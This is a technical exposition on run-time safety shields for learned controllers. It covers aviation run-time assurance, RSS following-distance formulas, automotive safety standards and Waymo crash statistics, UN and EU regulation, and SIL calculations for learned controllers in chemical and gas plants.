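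The ASTM standard moves the burden of proof to the protective components, which must meet the design assurance level set by a safety assessment. This level rises with the harm that a failure could cause. For a shield that relies on stored action risks, the developer would have to verify the lookup program, the state estimator, and the fallback action. The program that computed these risks would also need scrutiny, and the machine-checked version of interval iteration by Kohlen and colleagues would be useful here.

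This arrangement is attractive because it makes a strict safety target more feasible to demonstrate. For large passenger aircraft, the usual target for a catastrophic failure is below one in a billion per flight hour. If the complex function goes wrong once in 1,000 hours, the monitor and backup together must fail in no more than one in a million such cases. Demonstrating such reliability is difficult but conceivable for a small monitor. Faults shared by the function and its monitor would raise the risk.

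ASTM F3269 describes an architecture and good practice, but following it does not amount to permission to fly. The first version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), was a guide for applicants preparing evidence for an aviation authority. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, including some from the FAA and Boeing, wrote a paper on the thinking behind the revision. Regulators therefore know the approach well, but an applicant still has to justify each use of it.

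### A safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of fixed rules for road vehicles (*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, 2017). The best-known rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front.

Suppose the rear car drives at speed v and the front car at speed w. The front car may suddenly brake at up to B. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react, during which it may still accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b or harder. The safe distance follows in three steps:

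1. During the response time, the rear car travels at most vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of at most v + aρ.
2. It then needs at most (v + aρ)² / 2b to stop.
3. The front car travels at least w² / 2B before it stops.

The gap at the start must cover the difference:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. For two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s², the distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres.

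| Changed assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 45 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 57 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or harder | 22 m |

At run time, the rule works as a shield whose check takes very little computation. While the gap is larger than d, the car may accelerate or brake freely within the assumed limits. Once the gap falls below d, the car must respond within ρ and brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. If the front car behaves as assumed, the rear car cannot hit it. With a shorter distance, the cars would collide if every worst case occurred at once. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof that RSS is safe and optimal for cars driving one behind the other. It also translates the model into program code in a way that preserves the proof.

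Other RSS rules cover sideways distance, right of way and places with poor visibility. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) summarises the promise of the full set of rules as zero accidents if every car follows them. If only some do, the promise is narrower, and a car that keeps its distance can still be hit from behind.

### Assumptions in place of a probability limit

The safe-distance formula contains no probabilities. It rules out a collision as long as its assumptions hold, and provides no guarantee otherwise. A limit of p = 0.001 instead accounts for the chance that the front car brakes unusually hard, and requires only that the total risk stay small.

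A broken assumption does not always cause a crash. With the 40-metre gap, suppose the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8. If the rear car keeps its speed during the response time and then brakes at 6 m/s², it needs only 23 metres. The formula combines several worst cases that seldom occur together, so the gap it gives is usually larger than necessary. But if worn tyres limit the rear car to 3 m/s² and the other worst cases occur, the rear car needs 59 metres and hits the car in front. The formula does not give the probability of either case.

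IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard, makes such assumptions explicit. It lists the kinds of assumption about other road users that a safety model must cover in common situations, such as how hard they may brake or accelerate and how quickly they respond, but leaves the numerical values to manufacturers and regulators. A regulator can then dispute the figure of 8 m/s² without having to find it in the planning software.

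Engineers have to look at how drivers behave to choose the maximum braking value. If one hard-braking manoeuvre in 1,000 exceeds 8 m/s² and one in 100,000 exceeds 10 m/s², choosing between the two values means judging how much risk is acceptable. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method, refers to studies that calibrate the rules on recorded driving and others that allow for uncertain perception. Both kinds of study reintroduce some of the probabilities that the formula leaves out.

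The table compares a budget shield with the three vehicle systems.

| System | Computed at run time | Guarantee | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget shield | Check of the proposed actions and budgets | Risk of the run at most p, if the model is correct | Proof, data for the model |
| ACAS X | Average cost of each advisory | None for the whole system; proofs for some advisories | Simulated encounters, partial proofs |
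| Auto GCAS | One predicted recovery | No ground collision, if prediction and map are accurate enough | Flight tests, record in service |
| RSS | Distance formula and similar rules | No collision of the kinds covered, if the assumptions hold | Proof, data on driver behaviour |

### Faults, hazards without a fault and the safety case

A manufacturer that puts a shield into a car has to consider more than the shield's action set. Three standards each cover part of this work. The delivery robot can illustrate all three, although they apply mainly to larger vehicles.

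ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when electronics or software malfunction. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how well a driver could still control it. The rating determines how rigorously they must develop and test the components involved. Suppose the robot's limit is 0.15 and the shortcut has an action risk of 0.19, so a threshold shield should block it. If a memory error changes the stored risk to 0.09, the shield lets the robot take the shortcut. A checksum would detect this error, and so would a check that no action risk is lower than the minimal risk, which is 0.1 here. The design also needs a response if the shield's processor stops, such as a separate timer that triggers the brakes.

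ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur even when every component works as designed, such as the icy bridge described earlier. Engineers have to search for conditions that cause these hazards, test the system in them, and reduce the risk or restrict where the vehicle may operate. They also need evidence that few dangerous conditions remain undiscovered. For a shield, this means checking the model's assumptions, its perception errors and the list of situations it covers. A proof that takes the model as given doesn't help with any of these checks.

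UL 4600 concerns the safety case, a structured argument that connects a claim about safety to the evidence for it. If the main claim is that the robot crashes with probability at most 0.2, the supporting claims could be that

- the learned intervals contain the true probabilities with 99.5% confidence;
- the shield keeps the risk within 0.196 for every model in those intervals;
- the program implements the shield correctly and in time;
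- the robot operates only in conditions like those in the data.

The first two claims give an overall risk of at most about 0.2, by the formula for combining confidence with risk. The proofs of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues support the second claim. The fourth claim is the hardest to support because the evidence must come from outside the model. UL 4600 also expects the manufacturer to keep comparing the argument with experience on the road. If robots start to crash on ice, the fourth claim and the safety case that depends on it have failed.

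### Evidence from miles driven

One could skip these arguments and simply count crashes. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive. The method is the one behind the rule of three. To show with confidence C that the probability of a fatal failure per mile is at most F, the fleet needs

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

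miles without a failure. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so F is 0.0000000109. With 95% confidence, n is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. One death on the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To estimate the rate to within 20%, the fleet would need about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

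At 25 miles per hour and ten decisions a second, a car makes 1,440 decisions per mile. If the risk were spread evenly across them, a shield would have to limit the risk per decision to about 8 in a trillion to match the human death rate. No realistic amount of data on single transitions could directly establish that the risk is that low.

Driverless fleets have now driven enough miles to provide more evidence about safety than RAND expected from test drives. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

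| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo's vehicles had about 3 of the most serious crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Allowing for chance in such a small count, the true reduction is at least about 85%, provided the benchmark is right. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a reliable comparison. Its total mileage is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths and to the average risk on all American roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets and excludes freeways.

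An outside study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports the overall picture. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, examined reports of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction varied from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for humans.

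The institute could not calculate rates for other companies, because companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. The good results therefore apply only to Waymo's cars, and they combine many software versions. A manufacturer that changes its planner or shield cannot assume that the old record still applies, but waiting for another 271 million miles before each update would be impractical.

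Crash counts measure the whole service, so they do not show how much any run-time check contributes, though comparing types of crash gives a hint. Compared with the benchmark, Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The rear-end reduction is probably smaller because those crashes include human drivers hitting a Waymo car from behind, which the Waymo car cannot prevent by keeping a safe following distance.

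### Rules for automated driving in 2026

On 24 June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that the forum added identical rules to two international agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, so a car approved in one can be sold in the others. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no such recognition. An official of the responsible working party expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027, but UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that they would do so about a month after the vote.

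The rules require manufacturers to run an audited safety management system, to test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, to record data in the vehicle, and to monitor the vehicle after sale. The central document is a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft contained qualitative requirements, such as that the system's driving must not cause a collision, but no numerical performance limits. Japan's representative made a similar point in the minutes accompanying UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The rules rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on tests with a fixed pass mark.

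Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the general standard is freedom from unreasonable risk and performance at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver. This is stricter than the benchmark in Waymo's comparison, an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers. It is also harder to measure, because nobody records how many miles careful drivers travel. A British proposal in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) would require each manufacturer to explain how it applies the standard. The manufacturer could compare the system with a model of a reference driver or assess the system's behaviour directly.

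National rules still differ. EU countries test and approve a vehicle before sale, while manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles against federal standards that must by law be specific and objective. A broad safety case is hard to fit into that system, and Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the UN text into its regulations. In February 2026, a member of Congress introduced a bill to replace state rules with a federal framework. In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the government was developing requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road. The government has also proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*.

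China has taken a more detailed approach. Its own mandatory standard sets safety baselines for different levels of automation and includes standardised test scenarios. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reported in June that the standard was complete and awaiting approval.

### Fixed rules or probability limits

Supporters of fixed rules can point to RAND's figures. If checking a probability takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving, a limit on that probability is of little use to a regulator before a car goes on sale. A model can provide an estimate sooner, but its estimate for rare crashes depends on the part of the model with the least data. The RSS distance requires only two speeds, a gap and a few stated constants, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues emphasise that RSS is transparent and interpretable. After a crash, an investigator can see from the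 car's records that it kept 30 metres when the rule required 40, whereas a single crash shows almost nothing about whether a car met a risk limit of one in a million.

The case for using probabilities is strongest where the worst case is always possible, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked van. If a car must be able to stop within 5 metres, with the same response time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 m/s² but without accelerating first, it can pass parked vehicles at only about 17 km/h. A fixed rule can allow higher speeds by assuming that nobody steps out on certain roads, but that assumption is acceptable only because such events are rare there. A probability limit would make that judgement explicit and could require a lower speed near a school than beside an empty warehouse.

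Probabilities also cover errors that fixed rules usually leave out. If the camera misses one parked car in 10,000, the distance formula does not help with that car, even though it is correct for every car the software detects. A rule about responsibility may also leave out crashes that somebody else caused. A limit on crashes includes them, which gives passengers reason to care about it.

Fixed rules seem the better choice for the check that runs in the car, because they are quick to compute and investigators can verify them afterwards. They are a poor basis for deciding how much danger is acceptable, which requires data on how often drivers brake at 10 m/s², how often cameras miss a car and how often the resulting situations end in a crash. A manufacturer could use a probabilistic model to choose the constants in the rule, then revise them when the fleet's crash reports differ from the model's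 predictions. The UN rules allow this, since a safety case can contain both kinds of argument, but each approval authority decides whether a stated risk is low enough.

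## Assurance methods for industrial controllers

Chemical plants used separate equipment for control and accident prevention long before anyone proposed shields. An ordinary controller keeps temperatures, pressures and levels near their targets. A safety instrumented system measures a few critical quantities with its own sensors. If a quantity crosses a fixed value, called the set point, the safety system closes a valve or cuts the power, whatever the ordinary controller is doing.

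Suppose a heated vessel may rupture above 12 bar. If the heater sticks at full power, the pressure rises by 0.1 bar a second, and the safety system needs 6 seconds to detect this and shut off the fuel. If the pressure stops rising then, the safety system must be set to trip below 11.4 bar. Plant engineers make this calculation once, for the fastest rise they consider possible, whereas model predictive shielding makes a similar one before every action. The plant's safety system therefore needs neither a model nor the controller's commands at run time.

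Machines use the same arrangement on a smaller scale. Opening a guard stops the saw blade, and stepping through a light beam stops the robot arm.

### From a hazard to an accident rate

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and programmable safety systems, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. The corresponding standards for machinery are ISO 13849 and IEC 62061.

Assurance starts with a hazard analysis. A team goes through the plant section by section and asks what would happen if, for example, a flow stopped or a pressure rose too high. For each possible accident, the team lists the causes and the protection layers that could prevent it. It then multiplies the frequency of each cause by the probability that each layer fails, which is valid only if the layers fail independently.

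For the vessel, suppose the pressure control fails once in ten years and the relief valve fails to open one time in 100. Without a safety system, the vessel would rupture once in 1,000 years on average. If the company tolerates one rupture in 200,000 years, the safety system may fail on at most one demand in 200. This probability of failure on demand, 0.005, determines the safety integrity level (SIL) that the system needs:

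| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The vessel needs SIL 2. The middle column applies to low-demand systems, which the instrument maker PR electronics defines as those that have to act less than once a year. The last column applies to systems that have to act more often or continuously, as most machine guards do.

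The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) lists the formulas for the probability of failure on demand. For a single channel of sensor, logic and valve, and ignoring repair times and the faults that the system detects by itself, the formula reduces to

PFD = λ · T / 2

Here λ is the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden until somebody tests the system, and T is the time between tests. A hidden fault lasts for half the test interval on average. With one such failure per million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours), the result is 0.0044. The vessel then ruptures 0.1 · 0.01 · 0.0044 = 0.0000044 times a year, or once in about 230,000 years, which meets the target. If the maintenance crew tests the same equipment only every second year, the rupture rate doubles and the vessel misses its target.

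Adding a second channel, so that either channel can shut off the fuel, would reduce the probability of failure on demand by a factor of about 170 if the channels failed independently. If 5% of the failures affect both channels, for instance because the same deposit blocks both sensors, the probability falls only by a factor of about 18, to 0.00024, and the shared failures account for about nine-tenths of it.

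This arithmetic covers only random equipment failures. Software does not wear out, and design errors have no failure rate to look up, so IEC 61508 also prescribes how developers specify, review and test a safety system, with stricter methods at higher integrity levels. A system must meet these requirements as well as the numerical target to qualify for a level.

### Converting a shield's limit into failures per hour

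The shield experiments in earlier sections mostly used limits between 0.001 and 0.2 per episode, while SIL 3 allows fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. To compare the two, the per-episode limit can be converted to an hourly rate. If the shielded system reaches its limit p and the risk is spread evenly over an episode of t hours, the hourly rate is −ln(1 − p) / t, or about p/t when p is small.

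| Limit per episode | 10-minute episode | 1-hour episode | 24-hour episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.006 per hour | 0.001 per hour | 0.00004 per hour |
| 0.01 | 0.06 per hour | 0.01 per hour | 0.0004 per hour |
| 0.2 | 1.3 per hour | 0.22 per hour | 0.009 per hour |

For one-hour episodes, even the strictest of these limits allows 10,000 times as many events per hour as SIL 3. For day-long episodes, the factor is about 400. Most of the simulated episodes have no real duration, so the factor depends on the length one assigns to them.

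The two figures count different events, so they do not show that the shield is 10,000 times worse than the safety system. The SIL figure counts failures of sensors, processors and valves, assuming that the shutdown prevents the accident if the equipment works. The shield's figure is calculated on the assumption that the equipment works, and counts violations in a model of the process.

A low risk limit in the shield and a reliable computer cannot substitute for each other. Running a shield with a risk limit of 0.001 on a SIL 3 computer does not lower that limit. If a shield has a limit of one in a billion but its computer fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, the total risk over an hour is about one in 100,000.

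The figures can be combined, though. Let q be the probability that the shield's own equipment fails dangerously during an episode, and let f be the probability that a separate safety system fails on demand. If a violation in the shield's model means that the process reaches the safety system's set point, and if the failures are independent, then

accident probability per episode ≤ (p + q) · f

Suppose a learned controller runs the vessel for one batch a day, under a shield with a limit of 0.001 per batch. If the shield's computer fails once in a million hours, q is 0.000024 per batch. The vessel then reaches its set point at most 0.37 times a year. With the safety system and relief valve from before, it ruptures at most once in about 61,000 years, so it misses its target. To meet the target, the shield would need a limit of about 0.00029. A designer who learned the shield's model from data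 would also have to allow for the chance that the model is wrong.

With a limit of 0.01, the vessel could reach its set point 3.65 times a year, which is too often for the simple product to be accurate. The product gives 0.016 failures to act per year, but the safety system's equipment fails only 0.009 times a year. When demands are this frequent, a demand usually occurs after a hidden fault develops and before the next test, so the standards use failures per hour instead.

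It is also an error to treat p as a probability of failure on demand. A shield limits how high the risk can be, but it does not divide the controller's own risk by a fixed factor, as a relief valve does. Suppose the unshielded learned controller would cause one overpressure in ten years, or 0.00027 per daily batch. That is already within the limit of 0.001, so a fully permissive shield would leave the controller unchanged. Overpressures would continue at the same rate, rather than falling to one in 10,000 years as multiplying by p would suggest.

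A separate scanner could cut power to the delivery robot's motor when an obstacle is too close. If the scanner fails on one demand in 100, the crash probability with one shortcut falls from 0.19 to 0.0019, provided that cutting the power would prevent all of those crashes. On the icy bridge, the robot can still slide into the obstacle after the scanner correctly cuts the power.

### Learned controllers in working plants

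Learned controllers already run some industrial equipment directly, mostly in place of the ordinary controller. In 2018 Google and its research company DeepMind described a system that cooled several of Google's data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how possible settings would affect energy use, and the system picked the most efficient ones that met its constraints. It discarded settings whose predicted effect was too uncertain and checked the rest against limits written by the operators. The local control system checked them again before carrying them out. Operators could switch back to conventional automatic rules at any time. DeepMind reported average energy savings of about 30%.

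The two checks function as a post-shield, though they are not called one, with the conventional rules as the backup controller. However, the limits were fixed ranges without probabilities attached. The operators also kept the system in a narrower range than the equipment could tolerate, giving up some savings for reliability.

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of plant control systems, used a reinforcement learning program to run a distillation column for 35 days at a plant of the chemical company JSR (Yokogawa, 2022). The column separates two substances with similar boiling points and uses as much waste heat as possible. Rain or snow can disrupt it. Until the test, experienced operators set its valves by hand.

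The program learned on a simulator built from the plant's design data. The engineers then compared its choices with live data and past operating records, including periods when something had gone wrong. They also asked veteran operators whether they agreed with its instructions. They connected the program to the valves only after these checks, and did so through the plant's existing control system. The interlocks stayed in place, and the staff had a plan in case the program malfunctioned.

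The plant, by then part of ENEOS Materials, adopted the system permanently after almost a year of operation. Yokogawa (2023) reported no problems in that time and a 40% cut in steam use and carbon dioxide emissions compared with manual control. A well-tuned automatic controller would have left less room for improvement. The same learned model stayed in use after a maintenance shutdown changed parts of the plant.

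A larger installation followed in October 2025 at the oil company Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several coordinated learning agents control the removal of acid gases there (Gas Processing News, *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents*, 2025). Yokogawa introduced them in three phases, again after training on a simulator, and again relied on the plant's existing safety functions (Hydrocarbon Engineering, *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*). *Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco’s Fadhili Gas Plant* (Cook, 2025) reports that the plant used 10 to 15% less steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases, and about 5% less power.

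These cases are good evidence that learned control can work for long periods and save energy, but very weak evidence about rare accidents. By the rule of three, 840 hours without a dangerous failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only a rate above one in 280 hours. A full year without one rules out a rate above one in about 2,900 hours. To show a rate below one in ten million hours, a plant would have to run without a dangerous failure for about 3,400 years. The safety of these plants therefore depends on interlocks and shutdown systems that engineers assessed before the learned controller was installed.

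Even that assessment may need review. If the old controller reached a set point once in ten years and the learned one reaches it every year, the accident rate is ten times higher even though the safety system has not changed.

### Rules on AI in safety functions

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 predates the current wave of machine learning and advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is more specific. It distinguishes between AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. As a technical report, it describes methods and risks but sets no requirements.

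A shield can fall under all three headings. A verified program that looks up stored action risks is a conventional safety function around an AI controller. If an algorithm learned those risks from data, machine learning contributed to the function's design. If the shield uses a neural network to identify the system's state, the function itself contains AI, which is the hardest case to justify.

The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440 (*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*), was still in preparation in 2026. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples of application, closed in April.

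The European Union's Machinery Regulation is binding law and applies from 20 January 2027. If a safety component uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", the manufacturer must involve an independent assessment body. Machines with such behaviour must stay within their defined task and movement space and remain correctable at all times. This comes close to a legal description of a safe action set, although the wording does not allow a tolerated probability of violation. The manufacturer can still use probabilities in the required risk assessment, since the regulation defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm.

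Another clause, which affects shields that learn while they operate, forbids the machine and its operators from changing a safety function's settings or rules where this could create a hazard. The ban explicitly includes the learning phase. The shield that shortens a train's braking distance as measurements come in would have to meet such a rule if it were used in a machine. The machine's manufacturer could argue that the proof covers every setting the shield can reach, but could not argue this for the shields that are recomputed every 1,000 episodes with no confidence level.

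The testing company Intertek (2025) notes that the regulation gives no technical definition of "self-evolving" and warns that the term covers far more systems than many technologists think. Manufacturers should therefore not assume that a network whose weights are frozen after training is exempt.

In the summer of 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the rules again by removing machinery from the part of the AI Act whose requirements for high-risk systems apply directly. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the change is meant to spare manufacturers two separate assessments of the same component, and notes that the real level of protection will depend on what the Commission writes.

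Trade unionists object to the wait. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person, so the emergency brake never engages. The driver has no record that would show why. Ståhl and Romani argue that manufacturers can follow the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but that standards cannot replace legal protection.

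The delay is real, but moving machinery out of the AI Act did not cause it, because the same regulation postponed the Act's requirements for AI in regulated products to the same date. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will also require self-evolving systems to record their safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. The forklift example still shows a gap, because those records are only for manufacturers to demonstrate compliance to a national authority, and that clause gives the driver no right to them.

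The 2026 regulation also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety function, which now depends on what the provider intends the system to do. Systems meant only to optimise performance do not count, so the definition would normally exclude a learned controller that saves steam but include a shield added to prevent harm. This gives manufacturers an incentive to leave the shield out or describe it as an efficiency feature. The definition also covers any component whose failure endangers people, so its effect will depend heavily on how strictly authorities apply this second test.

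### Where a shield could sit

The easiest place to put a shield is inside the ordinary controller, leaving the safety system unchanged. The shield then needs no integrity level, and the process reaches the safety system's set point less often. If a learned controller overheats the vessel in one daily batch out of 20, the safety system shuts it down about 18 times a year. A shield that limits the probability of overheating to 0.001 per batch reduces this to an average of at most one shutdown in about three years. This is useful even if no regulator gives credit for it, because shutdowns are expensive and restarting a plant is often riskier than running it.

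IEC 61511 restricts how much credit the designer can claim for such a shield. Unless the ordinary control system meets the standard's requirements for safety systems, the designer may not assume that it causes dangerous situations less often than once in 100,000 hours, or 0.00024 times per daily batch. The vessel needs a limit of 0.00029, which is just above this floor, so the designer could claim it in full. For a shield with a limit of 0.00001, the designer could still claim only 0.00024.

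Protective functions in the ordinary controller face a similar cap. According to the safety consultancy Kenexis, they may reduce the calculated risk by a factor of at most 10, and the analysis of any one accident can include at most two items from that control system. Kenexis adds that a standby controller ready to take over does not count as redundancy. Two copies of a shield with the same wrong model would not provide redundancy either.

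The designer could instead claim the shield as a separate protection layer. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, treats a control system as safety related if it significantly reduces the risk of a hazard and helps to bring the overall risk to a tolerable level. A shield claimed as a protection layer fits this description. It would need its own processor and would have to be able to override the controller's commands whatever fault the controller has. The developer would have to justify the model as well as the software, and do so again whenever the process changes, for example with a new catalyst or a larger pump.

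Sensors are probably the biggest obstacle. The vessel's safety system needs one pressure reading, while a shield may need ten measurements to work out the state. If each sensor has one hidden dangerous failure per million hours, and any of them can mislead the shield, the ten sensors together have one per 100,000 hours. Because a shield acts continuously, that is the entire failure rate SIL 1 allows, which leaves none for the processor and the valves.

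For most plants, it therefore seems better to keep the simple shutdown system as the credited layer and use the shield to protect production. The exception is a shield small enough to check by hand, and plants already use some of these. For example, an interlock on a large gas burner blocks ignition until fans have cleared the furnace of leftover gas. It is a classical shield with a single rule, because it blocks one action in one set of states and allows no risk under its model.
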